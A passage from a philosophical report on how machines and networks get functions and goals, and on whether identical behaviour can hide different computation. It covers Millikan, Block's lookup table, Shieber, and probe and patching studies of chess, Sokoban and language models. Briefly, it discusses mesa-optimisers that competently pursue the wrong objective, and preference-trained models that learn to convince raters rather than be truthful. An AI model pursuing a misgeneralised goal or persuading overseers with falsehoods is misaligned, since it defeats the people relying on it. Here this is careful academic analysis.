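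This excludes the rock, however anyone labels its temperatures, because a rock has no parts organised to perform functions. It also excludes the stomach, which has such parts, because the stomach's function is to digest food, and a rule that ignored the chemistry would leave that function out. A device that replaced incoming digits at random would be excluded because it would follow no suitable rule.

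On the mechanistic account, a machine can also compute wrongly. Suppose the original route machine numbers each square by adding 1 to the number of the square before it, and the last binary digit of the memory cell that holds the result sticks at 0. The mark's own square gets 0. The next square should get 1, but the cell stores 0, and this repeats until every square has the number 0 and the counter has no lower number to follow. If computation is only causal structure, this machine is correctly computing another function, "add 1 and round down to an even number". On the mechanistic account, the machine fails to compute what it should, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts as a possible advantage of the account.

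A defender of the causal view could reply that the machine computes without error and only fails to do what its users want. That may be right, but it judges correctness by the users' wishes, which are one of the proposed sources of function.

A system can also have the function of computing without computing towards a goal. A pocket calculator is for adding, whatever anyone wants the sums for. In the route machine, the adding is there to get the counter to the mark, and a further function is needed to connect the adding to that result.

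### What somebody intended

The most familiar source of a system's purpose is its maker's intention. According to *Doing Things with Things*, a book on the design and use of everyday objects, people usually take an artifact's teleological or "proper" function to be what somebody designed it to do. Intentions make failure easy to understand, because a thing can fail to do what its maker intended. Millikan recalls a story in which Christopher Robin makes a train brake and calls it a very good brake, although it hasn't worked yet. The joke is that he calls it good, but people accept that it is a brake because he made it to be one.

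The route machine's designer intended the counter to reach the mark and the rewriting to save time, so the rewritten table as a whole has a purpose. But no one intended any particular line of it. If one stretch of the table keeps a running count that steers the counter, the designer never meant that stretch to steer. An engineer who discovers the count and starts to rely on it could perhaps give the stretch the function of steering. Another engineer might then rely on it for something else, and the stretch would have two functions without any change in the machine.

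Some philosophers don't judge purpose by individual intentions alone. *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective* argues that theories modelled on biology are wrong about selection and fitness, and that we should instead study how people reproduce and use things in their material culture. This approach suits screwdrivers, which people have copied and used for generations, but is less helpful for a week-old table that exists in only one machine.

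Philosophers also dispute whether intentions are a separate source of purpose. Millikan has claimed that there is no theoretically interesting line between biological and intentional purposes, since intentions get their own functions from history. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) replies that the brain mechanisms behind an intention may have a biological function, but it doesn't follow that the intention is purposeful only because of that function. Both sides can agree that the designer's intention gives the route machine a function.

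### What earlier versions were kept for

Larry Wright proposed in 1976 that a system does something for the sake of a goal if the behaviour tends to bring the goal about and occurs *because* it has that tendency. Millikan denies that this overlaps with her own account, since Wright's "because" does not refer to the past, although readers often group the two. She also objects that any threshold for how strong the tendency has to be would be arbitrary.

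In Millikan's theory, an item has a *direct proper function* if it is a copy of earlier items that had a certain effect, and it exists because they had that effect. Pumping blood is a direct proper function of the heart. An item has a *derived proper function* if it was produced by a device whose function is to bring about some effect, and which normally does so by producing such items.

Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, explains how this gives functions to new things. A honeybee that has found nectar performs a dance, and the other bees fly where it directs them. The mechanism that produces the dances has the function of matching each dance to the position of the nectar. If the nectar is to the southeast, the dance has the function of sending bees southeast, even if no bee has danced it before. The dance inherits only the functions that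 it helps the mechanism perform, not any unrelated ones the mechanism might have.

The designer wrote the rewriting procedure to get the counter to the mark sooner, by producing tables that suit the grids the machine meets. Any table the procedure produces in the normal way therefore inherits that function, before anyone has run it and even if it doesn't work.

An item has a derived function only if it was produced "in the normal way". If a stray electrical pulse alters one instruction and happens to shorten the route, the altered instruction has no derived function, because the rewriting procedure did not produce it. Intermediate cases are less clear, since Roloff requires only that the item's production approximate to the normal explanation, and the definition doesn't specify how closely. A product also can't inherit a function that its producer lacks, so if the rewriting procedure had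 itself come about by chance, its tables would have no derived functions.

Garson accepts that derived functions would work but finds them inelegant. He and David Papineau propose that a process can create new functions by keeping some things and discarding others, even when it copies nothing. Garson's examples include connections in the brain that survive while others disappear, and behaviour that an animal repeats because it was rewarded. On this view, if the route machine tries many changes and keeps those that shorten journeys, the function of the surviving lines is to shorten journeys.

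The two theories would disagree if the designer wrote the rewriting procedure to save memory but mistakenly made it keep whichever lines shorten journeys. On Garson's view, the surviving lines would be for shortening journeys, while on Roloff's they would be at best for saving memory, and perhaps for nothing, since the procedure would never have worked as the designer intended.

### Whether training is a kind of selection

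Goldstein and Levinstein extend the historical view to language models. They argue that training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses, to reduce error, much as natural selection changes biological traits. On this view, the function of a particular arrangement of weights is whatever it did to reduce error during training.

Training resembles selection only loosely. Suppose a network has a single weight, *w*, and multiplies its input by it. For an input of 1 the right output is 3, but *w* is 1, so the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. The training program calculates the slope of the error, 2(*w* − 3) = −4, and subtracts, say, a tenth of it from *w*, which moves *w* to 1.4. The program corrected the only weight there was, rather than trying out a population of weights and discarding the worst. Once *w* reaches 3, the correction is 0, and the weight stays as it is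 because it works. So training keeps what succeeds, as Garson's theory requires, but it doesn't obviously choose among competitors.

Engineers choose among competing networks when they train several and release the best one. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that such choices make AI systems products of selection at least as much as other artifacts are. They add that on some theories learning alone is enough. On Nicholas Shea's theory, for example, an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to establish the behaviour that produces it, and both natural selection and learning from feedback can establish behaviour in this way. Millikan's theory doesn't require the weights to compete either, because a training program made to produce networks that do a certain task can pass that function on to them.

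It is harder to say what training selects *for*. A frog snaps at any small black thing that flies past. According to Shea, this behaviour is for catching flies, or nutritious objects, because only these kept earlier frogs alive. A frog that swallows a flying pellet has therefore made a mistake, even though a pellet is the sort of thing it always snaps at.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies this reasoning to the two main stages of a language model's training. In *pre-training*, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program corrects it when the actual text differs. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write "Warsaw". A model that gives "Warsaw" as the capital is wrong about Poland but has predicted the text correctly. Pre-training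 would not correct this answer, so the function of a model with no other training is only to produce probable text. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also finds it difficult to locate a function in pre-training that is directed at things in the world.

Many models then go through a second stage, in which people compare pairs of answers. Developers train another network, the reward model, on these preferences and use its scores to adjust the original model. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if the people prefer truthful answers, the model acquires the function of producing them. They call this its *ultimate* function, which it performs through its *proximate* function of predicting the next piece of text. On this view, a false answer is a failure even if it is the most probable one.

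It seems too quick to conclude that a model trained on human preferences has the function of being truthful. Raters can reward only what they believe is true, and the reward model can reward only what resembles the answers they preferred, so a convincing falsehood scores as well as a truth. One could still say that the model's function is to be truthful, as the function of a frog's snapping is to catch flies, if true answers usually won because they were true. Where raters couldn't tell true answers from false ones, the training history better supports the view that the function is to convince them.

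The choice of function also affects how to interpret an experiment. In 2023, Chen and colleagues trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from the internal activity of two language models. When they pushed the activity away from a city's correct position, the models became much worse at naming the city's country. This appears to be evidence that the models use a map of the world. However, both models had only been pre-trained, so on the historical view Chen and colleagues should have scored the answers by how probable they were, not by whether they were true. They would also need to compare the effect with that of disturbing any record of which place names tend to occur together. The two kinds of record could be separated, because people may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra.

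A function of this kind might be temporary. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a model whose prompt lists a few colour words, each with a code for its mixture of red, green and blue. The model must then give the code for a new word. The examples set a standard that its answer can meet or miss. They think the model may acquire a function from these examples, although its weights don't change and the function lasts only as long as the prompt.

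### A network with no history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree near him in a swamp, destroying his body and, by coincidence, turning the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman means nothing by the sounds he makes and has no thoughts, because he has never encountered anything to think about. Millikan had described a similar double in 1984 and stressed its lack of an evolutionary history.

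A network can have such a double too. Suppose someone fills a network's memory with random numbers that happen to match the weights of a network trained to find routes. The two networks make the same moves on every grid, get the same scores for goal-directedness, and respond identically when an experimenter makes the same change to their internal states. Yet on the historical view only the trained network has a function, so if both send the counter into a wall, only the trained one has made a mistake.

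Millikan accepts this result. She compares a double's apparent heart to fool's gold, which looks enough like gold to deceive people. She says her definition is a theory of what purposes are, like the theory that water is H₂O, so imaginary cases that clash with ordinary usage don't refute it. Nothing nearly as complex and well organised as a human being has ever existed without a history of selection. Present abilities are therefore excellent *evidence* of function, as red litmus paper is evidence of acid, but they don't constitute it.

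Her argument from improbability works well for large networks. If a network has 1,000 weights of 16 binary digits each, the chance of matching them all at random is about 1 in 10⁴⁸¹⁶. But if a network has ten weights that can each be only 1 or −1, the chance is 1 in 1,024, so a random match could easily happen.

Millikan's better argument is that present abilities don't by themselves determine what counts as failure. A mouse tends to escape from cats, but not under water or just after swallowing cyanide. We could say it escapes under normal conditions, but these can't simply be the average conditions for mice. If someone threw every mouse except one into outer space, the remaining mouse would not then be built for life in a vacuum. Millikan concludes that normal conditions have to be something like those in which earlier mice's abilities helped them survive. The same problem arose when the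 engineer pushed the counter beyond the numbered squares, because a record of what the machine does under each disturbance doesn't show which disturbances it ought to withstand.

In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan argues that because Swampman has no history, nothing makes one use of his brain correct and another incorrect, and making soup is as much its function as thinking is. She allows only that his organs may work well or badly relative to an observer's interests.

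That exception matters a great deal for machines, because once somebody notices that the random network finds routes and starts using it, the user's interests supply a standard. An engineer would then fix its errors as readily as those of the trained network. If people copy the file because the network finds routes, the copies have a direct proper function on Millikan's theory, since they exist because of what the original did. Only the random network that nobody has yet noticed remains in dispute.

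### What the system contributes now

Philosophers who define a part's function by what it does now deny that history is needed. On Cummins's causal role account, the parts of the random network have the same functions as those of the trained one because they do the same things. New lines in the route machine's table have functions as soon as they can do something that helps explain how the counter moves.

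Millikan considers this a good account of what a thing functions *as*, but not of what it is *for*. Clouds, for example, function as rain producers in the water cycle, but they have no purpose.

Piccinini wants an account of function that provides a standard for failure, which causal-role accounts lack, without depending on a system's history. *The Ontology of Functional Mechanisms*, which he wrote with Corey Maley, defines teleological functions as stable contributions to the objective goals of organisms, above all survival and inclusive fitness (roughly, success in passing on genes, including through relatives). Artifacts can have functions as well as organs, because they also contribute to organisms' goals. The random network would have a function if it regularly helped its users, whatever the origin of its weights. Swampman's heart is a harder case, because Maley and Piccinini require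 the organism to belong to a biological population, and Swampman doesn't.

On this account, a newly rewritten stretch of the route machine's table seems to have no function until it makes a regular contribution. One could try to avoid this delay by identifying a part's function from its later effects. Bigelow and Pargetter (1987), in *Functions*, observe that people describe the function of teeth or a nutcracker by a later effect, such as pulping food or breaking a nut. An unused nutcracker is already for cracking nuts, but most people know this because they know about other nutcrackers or about the person who made it.

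The same difficulty affects malfunction. As The Brains Blog reports, it is hard to explain malfunction by what an individual part contributes, since a broken part contributes nothing. Newer versions of the account therefore refer to what parts of that *type* regularly contribute, and Piccinini, in *Function Drives Structural Development*, relates this to reference classes within a population. A heart that can't pump is defective because other hearts pump. If a table exists in only one machine, the engineer has to find something else to compare it with, and the obvious choice is earlier versions of the table. The judgement then relies on history again, as evidence if not as part of the definition.

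Piccinini, in *Teleological Functions*, also tries to explain how much work a part should be doing at a given time. A full stomach may stop digesting because its owner is running hard or because of poison. It contributes nothing in either case, but only the poisoned stomach is malfunctioning. Piccinini argues that organs share limited resources, so the stomach's inactivity during a run is a reasonable trade-off because the muscles need the blood more urgently, whereas poison stops digestion for no such reason.

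### A part with a new job

Suppose the part of the route machine's table that keeps a running count originally counted numbered squares to determine when the machine should stop numbering. A later rewrite makes the count determine which way the counter turns. On Cummins's account, this part of the table gains the function of steering as soon as it can steer, and loses the function of stopping the numbering when it no longer contributes to that. On Piccinini's account, steering becomes its function once steering regularly helps the users.

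On the historical theories, the stretch's function depends on why it is still there. If the machine kept it through later rewritings because it steered well, its function is now to steer. If it survives only because nothing has deleted it, and it steers by accident, it merely functions as a steering device, as a rock can function as a paperweight. An engineer who considered only the designer's intentions would still call it a device for stopping the numbering, and would have to call it broken even when the counter always reached the mark. That judgement would be a poor guide to repairs, which suggests that the intention to reach the mark should take precedence over intentions about the parts.

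### What would count as a malfunction

Consider again the machine that sends the counter away from the mark. Its instruction is faulty if the designer's intentions decide the matter, because the designer wanted the counter to reach the mark. But if the present users' intentions count instead, and they want the counter to stay away, the instruction is working properly.

On Millikan's theory, as Roloff explains it, the engineer should find out where the instruction came from. If the rewriting procedure produced it in the normal way, the instruction inherited the function of getting the counter to the mark and is failing at it. If an electrical pulse produced it, the instruction has no function of its own to fail at, though it stops the rest of the table from performing its function.

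On Garson's theory, the engineer should ask what the instruction did that made the machine keep it. Perhaps a broken timer recorded long journeys as short ones, and the machine kept the instruction because it made journeys longer. If so, the instruction is doing what the machine kept it for, and the fault is in the timer. This doesn't settle whether the machine still has its original goal.

On Cummins's account, the engineer can't identify a fault. The instruction contributes to the machine's ability to avoid the mark, and the machine has lost an ability it used to have. Piccinini can call this a malfunction if arrivals help the users and instructions of this type normally produce them, but he would first have to rule out a trade-off. Nothing is wrong if the machine is briefly holding the counter back while it uses its only free memory to renumber a changed grid. The machine needs repair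 if the counter is still moving away after the renumbering has finished.

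## Whether identical behaviour can hide different kinds of computation

Two route machines could send the counter over exactly the same squares even if one works out each route and the other looks up each move in a stored table. No behavioural criterion could distinguish them, so the observer Turing described in 1947 would have to call both machines intelligent or neither. In 1981 the American philosopher Ned Block argued that treating them alike would be a mistake, because intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

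### A machine that looks up its conversation

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* attacked a view many readers had taken from Turing's 1950 paper. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block first made the view as strong as he could. Judges are easy to fool, so he removed the judge and assumed that somebody could define a "sensible" reply. A paralysed person may be intelligent without behaving intelligently, so he required only the capacity for intelligent behaviour. On the resulting view, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people.

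Suppose the conversation lasts an hour. People can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Programmers list every possible conversation in which the second party's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. A version that needs less storage uses a tree, with a single reply for each remark the judge might make at each point.

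This machine has the required capacity, because its list covers whatever the judge types. Yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block concluded that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, although one is intelligent and the other isn't. His argument excludes only some ways of producing behaviour. It doesn't require intelligent beings to work as humans do, and he thought it would be chauvinism to deny intelligence to imagined Martians with a very different psychology. He admitted he couldn't say much about what the machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness" in how it processes information.

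Block's original story doesn't quite contradict Turing's 1947 remarks, because Turing's machine made progress that nobody had foreseen, whereas somebody wrote every reply in Block's list. But Block added in a footnote that the machine would be no more intelligent if its tapes had arisen by cosmic accident. Nobody would have foreseen those replies either, and they would be just as useful, so useful results that nobody foresaw are not enough for intelligence. Turing also supposed that the machine changed its instructions for a "good reason", which is a condition on how the machine works.

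In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the computer scientist Drew McDermott doubts that the table is as stupid as it looks. He supposes that cognitive scientists have written a program that models a human mind. Another program could convert it into a table of everything it would say in an hour, with the length of each pause, so nobody would have to think up the replies. McDermott regards the table as an "optimized" version of the original program, with the same intelligence but a shorter life. He thinks people dismiss the table because they look only at the simple procedure that searches it.

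Programmers often replace a calculation with stored results. A program that needs the squares of the numbers from 0 to 9 may keep a list of them instead of multiplying. The answers are the same, but the program no longer multiplies when it runs. Likewise, if the original program thought, it may have done so only while the table was being built. McDermott does show that a table's replies could come from something intelligent other than a team of programmers. It is less clear that the table itself would then be intelligent, and his argument doesn't apply to the accidental table, which no program produced.

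### How large the table would be

Block roughly estimated the table's size from the psychologist George Miller's figure of about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. He supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences. That allows (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree is smaller because it stores one reply to each remark, so only the judge's 50 sentences multiply the possibilities, but it still has 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. Even a short exchange produces too many branches to store, with 10⁴⁵ after three remarks by the judge and 10¹²⁰ after eight.

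Shieber (2006, *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*) cites an estimate that the universe can store about 10¹²⁰ bits, and raises it to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. English carries about one bit of information per character, so a lookup table of that size could cover conversations of up to about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say.

The supplement to Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, gives the calculation in a more general form. The longest conversation that a table can cover, in seconds, is

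*t* = log₂(*S*) / β,

where *S* is the number of bits in the store and β is the rate at which speech conveys information. At 200 words a minute and 5 bits a word, β is about 16.7 bits per second. Each further bit of conversation doubles the table, so a store 1,000 times as large gains only about 0.6 seconds.

| Store | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| As large as the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
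| The same, if the universe were ten times older | 37.2 seconds |
| As large as possible, if a signal must cross the store during the conversation | 27.1 seconds |
| One mile in radius, with a million million bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

A Planck volume is a cube about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres across, and Shieber calls one bit in each a gross overestimate. The store in the last row is closer to what engineers could build. It would hold about 1.7 × 10²⁸ bits, or nearly 2⁹⁴, and dividing the exponent 94 by 16.7 gives about 5.6.

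Block had already replied to the objection about size. He was attacking an account of what intelligence is, so a single conceivable machine with the capacity but no intelligence refutes it, even if nobody could build the machine. He also suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, in which case the tapes could fit inside a head. Shieber accepts that such a machine is conceivable and that passing the test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He claims that passing is still extremely strong evidence against memorisation.

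This claim depends on a statistical argument. Suppose a system would reply sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations. If a judge tries *k* conversations chosen at random, Shieber puts the probability that the system replies sensibly in more than three-quarters of them below *e*^(−*k*/16). For 1,000 conversations, this is less than 1 in 10²⁷. A system that passes must therefore be able to reply sensibly in a large share of all possible conversations, including untried ones, and no physical store could hold that many replies.

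The reply is convincing for judges who choose their questions at random, but ordinary judges ask whatever comes to mind, and a machine's makers could prepare for the most common questions. Shieber's result also rules out only a lookup table. He says in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) that he has answered Block's argument but has not proved that the test is sufficient, since another argument against it might succeed.

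Whether the size limit answers Block's objection depends on what Turing meant. McDermott reports a suggestion by Copeland and Diane Proudfoot that Turing claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in the test thinks. If so, Block's machine is not a counterexample, because it is too large to exist in the universe. But if Turing was saying what intelligence consists in, Block's example still refutes him. The narrower claim is compatible with Block's view, because a capacity can be good evidence of a certain kind of processing without being the same thing as that processing.

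Some philosophers would add that an intelligent system must avoid this explosive growth. Block pointed out that this condition is about internal processing, so anyone who adds it concedes his main point. The condition may also be too strict, because human brains might postpone the growth for long enough without avoiding it. He also described a computer that imitates a person by calculating the movements of every particle in that person's body. It needs no giant table, and Block thought it arguably wasn't intelligent either. This example is much less persuasive, and Shieber reports that Block later said the claim went too far.

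The route machine shows when the size of a lookup table matters in practice. On a grid of 5 by 5 squares, the counter and the mark can occupy 25 × 24 = 600 pairs of squares, and each of the other 23 squares can be open or blocked, which makes about 5 billion situations. Storing the best move for each takes two bits, so the complete table takes about 1.3 gigabytes and would fit on a phone. On a grid of 10 by 10, there are about 3 × 10³³ situations. If the machine has a few gigabytes of memory and succeeds on large grids drawn at random, the engineer can be sure that it isn't looking up every move, but it might still be following a few rules that work on most grids.

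### Search or rules that once worked

The modern dispute is about this last possibility. A trained network might compare possible outcomes and choose the best, or it might apply many rules of the form "in situations like this, do that".

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and others defined an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or something similar for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designers did the searching. By this definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, and its behaviour gives at most indirect evidence.

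They wanted the distinction because a system that searches may competently pursue the wrong objective in new situations. Suppose again that the mark was nearly always in the top right-hand corner. One machine follows the rule "go up or right, and follow any wall in the way". Another searches for the shortest route to the corner. Both ignore the mark when someone moves it. But if someone also builds an elaborate new maze, the first machine may move the counter in circles, while the second still takes it efficiently to the wrong place.

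Abram Demski objected in 2019 that some things steer towards an outcome without trying out options first. A guided missile, for example, makes one flight and corrects its course on the way. In 2020 Alex Flint proposed a definition that doesn't require internal search. Under it, a system is optimising if it tends to move from a wide range of starting states into a small range of target states, even when disturbed. This is close to Nagel's plasticity and persistence, and it has the same trouble excluding the ball in the bowl. Hubinger's definition easily excludes the ball, but it also excludes the missile, which is dangerous whether or not it searches.

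The definition also leaves it unclear what counts as search. When the original route machine numbers the squares, each step follows a simple rule, and the machine never lists complete routes to compare them. Yet computer scientists call this procedure breadth-first search, and it finds a shortest route on every grid that has one. So a system can search by following simple rules, and finding only such rules inside a network doesn't show that the network isn't searching. Finding "search" through a complicated enough translation of the network's states is also little evidence that the network searches, because of the triviality problem for causal abstraction.

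### Reading information and using it

Most research on this question starts with a probe, which may find a map or a plan that the network never uses. Suppose the route machine copies the mark's position into a memory cell that no later instruction reads. A probe could recover the position perfectly from that cell, but changing the cell would have no effect on the counter. An experimenter who only read the cell would mistake an unused record for part of the computation that moves the counter.

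Interventions can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose the machine keeps three copies of the position and goes by whichever value at least two of them share. Changing one copy never alters the route, even though the machine uses all three, but changing two to the same new value does. So if changing one part of a system has no effect, the system may still use the information in it. The result shows only that this part doesn't determine the outcome by itself.

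The same caution applies to the classifiers that Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera considered in 2024, which would detect goal-directedness from a model's internal activity. Such a classifier might respond to something that merely accompanies the pursuit of goals, such as a certain type of task. To check, researchers would have to change the activity it responds to and see whether the system's choices also changed.

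### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

In 2024 Erik Jenner and others examined Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with an ordinary search through possible moves. The researchers removed the search and studied the network alone, which proposes a move after a single pass over the position. The network could find a good move by recognising a familiar pattern, so its play doesn't show whether it looks ahead.

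Researchers used chess puzzles that the network solved but a weaker network didn't, and replaced the network's activity on one square with its activity from a slightly different position. The network's choice of move depended unusually strongly on the square where, after the opponent's reply, its following move would end. They also found parts of the network that carried information from that square to the square of the immediate move. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line. The probe alone might only have detected a pattern that usually leads to that move. The replacements show that the network used information about the later square, but not that it compared many alternative lines.

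Sokoban is a better test because players push boxes onto targets and can never pull them back, so one careless push may make a level impossible. Thomas Bush and others, and Mohammad Taufeeque and others, studied recurrent networks, which keep an internal state from one step to the next. Training had rewarded the networks for solving levels but had not given them a planning procedure.

In a 2025 paper, Bush and others trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together these directions form a plan, which improved when the network had extra steps to compute before it moved. By writing a different plan into the network's activity, they could steer it onto a route it would not otherwise have taken. This is evidence, which solved levels couldn't provide, that the network settles on parts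 of its route in advance and that its moves depend on them.

Taufeeque and others found a plan that predicted the network's actions about 50 steps ahead and also affected them. They noticed that the network sometimes moved in circles at the start of a level. Training had encouraged this circling, which gave the network more time to compute. An observer who saw only the moves might have put the circling down to confusion, and a measure such as Lee and McShea's would count many of the moves as wasted.

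In a later paper, also from 2025, Taufeeque and others worked out part of the procedure. Some groups of units mark the squares where a box will move in a particular direction. The connections between units extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another path can form. Each connection applies a fixed local rule, much as the route machine does when it numbers squares. Together the rules build paths, discard some and form others, a process best described as search. Whether the network satisfies Hubinger's definition is still debatable, because it has no obvious separate part that scores complete plans.

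### Planning a rhyme

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and others at the AI company Anthropic reported something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that produces text one piece at a time. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The model might have written most of that line without a plan and looked for a rhyme only at the end, and the couplet would have read the same.

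At the line break, before the model began the second line, its activity included patterns associated with "rabbit" and "habit". When the experimenters suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green". This changed the earlier words in the line as well as the last one. So, at least in this case, the model had selected the last word in advance and composed the line to reach it.

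This is planning in an ordinary sense, but it isn't clearly the search Hubinger described. Two candidate rhymes were active at once, and the experiment doesn't show how the model settled on one, or whether it compared the lines each would require. It might have learned a habit of calling up suitable rhymes at a line break. Unlike the stored replies in Block's machine, such a habit would still help it write lines that weren't in its training data.

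### A language model in a grid

Arghal and colleagues, whose experiments with keys and doors appear earlier in this report, also looked inside GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grids, a task similar to the route machine's. The model saw the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing and then chose one move. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and from open floors to mazes.

The model chose a best move less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference in 300 paired comparisons. This is some evidence that the model wasn't recalling memorised layouts or habitually heading for one corner. It doesn't distinguish search from a general rule such as "reduce the distance to the goal unless a wall is in the way", which works equally well in a mirror image.

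Another trial hints at what the rule might miss. When fog hid the squares the model hadn't yet come near, the model often doubled back needlessly and moved towards dead ends it had already seen. Its written reasoning focused on the next step and almost never mentioned earlier moves. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more capable model, made the same mistakes, except that it didn't walk into walls. A system that searched a map of what it had seen should rarely return to a known dead end. But the models might have failed at remembering the map rather than searching it, and these trials didn't examine their internals.

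Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model had a map in the ordinary grids by recording its activity just before it began to reason. They trained a probe to predict, from this activity and a square's coordinates, whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor, or lay outside the grid. A non-linear probe was right about 70 per cent of the time, and 75.7 per cent on 11 by 11 grids. It often labelled several squares near the true position as the agent or the goal, and it missed many walls. Even on the largest grids, though, its best estimate of either position was on average less than two steps off.

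A linear probe reached only 39.1 per cent on the 11 by 11 grids, and the paper concludes that the model stores the map non-linearly. The comparison with the non-linear probe supports this less than it appears to. For any given activity in the model, a linear probe with a square's coordinates among its inputs can only divide the grid into regions with straight borders, at most one region for each kind of square, so it couldn't map scattered walls however the model stored them. The non-linear probe may also have learned something about grids in general. The example grid in the prompt has walls along its whole outer edge, and if the test grids were similar, the coordinates alone would help the probe label those squares.

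A move that is wrong on the true grid might be right on the grid as the model represents it, so Arghal and colleagues also checked the model's mistakes against the decoded map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded one. They take this to mean that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

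But the moves as a whole fitted the true grid better. Averaged over the grid sizes, 86.9 per cent were right on the true grid and 82.5 per cent on the decoded one. The only level of wall density at which the decoded grid did better was 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 90.0 to 88.9 per cent. One can use the published percentages to work out roughly how 1,000 moves divide:

| A best move on | 7 by 7 grids | 15 by 15 grids |
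|---|---|---|
| Both grids | 888 | 657 |
| The true grid only | 85 | 130 |
| The decoded grid only | 13 | 128 |
| Neither grid | 14 | 85 |

On the smallest grids, the decoded map accounts for 13 of the 27 real mistakes, but 85 good moves would count as mistakes on that map. On the largest grids, the two numbers are almost equal. If the model were acting on the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better than they fit the true grid. The simplest explanation is that the probe introduced many of the map's errors. However, the probe read the model's activity before the reasoning began, so the errors may instead have been the model's own, and it may have corrected some of them while reasoning.

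A blurred map will also make some wrong moves look right by chance, because there are only four moves and often two of them are equally good. The 57.9 per cent figure would be more informative if it were compared with the figure for maps with random errors of the same size.

Another explanation, from Arghal and colleagues, is that choosing a single position for the agent and the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 likely positions, the moves fitted the decoded grids better than the true one. This explanation may be right, but if a move counts as correct whenever any of the positions would justify it, adding positions can never lower the score. A fair comparison would allow the true grid the same number of nearby alternatives.

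They also looked for plans, using a decoder that had to predict the next ten moves at once so that it couldn't infer later moves from its earlier predictions. Reasoning seems to have made the next move easier to decode, as the best decoder predicted it 41.5 per cent of the time before the reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards. Before the reasoning, it predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing among four moves. Reasoning also seems to have made the surroundings harder to decode, as the accuracy of the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent over the same period.

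Beating random guessing over five moves is not enough to show a plan, because routes often run straight. Suppose each move repeats the one before it 65 per cent of the time. A decoder that found the first move 41.5 per cent of the time and predicted the same move four more times would get all five right in 0.415 × 0.65⁴, or about 7.4 per cent, of cases. The activity might therefore contain little information beyond the next move. Comparing the decoder with one that always predicts a straight line would help to settle this.

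None of these results shows that the model used the information the probes decoded. Arghal and colleagues tested whether it did with pairs of small grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, chosen so that no move was best in both. They copied activity from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other, a method called *activation patching*. They did this separately at three of the model's layers, at the text of the grid and at the points before and after the reasoning. The model's move did not change in any of the 456 runs.

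Patching every layer at once did change the move, but only when they patched at the text of the grid or at the point just before the answer. In 144 control runs, where both grids called for the same move, patching changed nothing, so the method wasn't just disrupting the model. They conclude that the relevant information is spread over many layers. This fits the example of the three copies, since activity in the untouched layers could have preserved the original move.

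However, patching every layer reveals little about how the model chooses its move. Replacing all the activity at the text of the grid is nearly the same as giving the model the other grid. Replacing all the activity just before the answer includes the last layer, which directly determines the output, so we would expect the other grid's move however the model had chosen it. Even Block's machine would pass such a test, because swapping its whole record of a conversation for another would change its next reply.

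The Sokoban studies went further because the experimenters wrote a particular plan into the network, which then followed it. The matching experiment here would change only the goal's position, in the form the probe reads, and leave the rest of the activity alone. If the model then headed for the new position on grids the probe had never seen, taking sensible routes round the walls, the decoded map would be part of how it chooses its moves. The authors acknowledge that they have not yet established this causal link.

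## When a modified system is still pursuing the same goal

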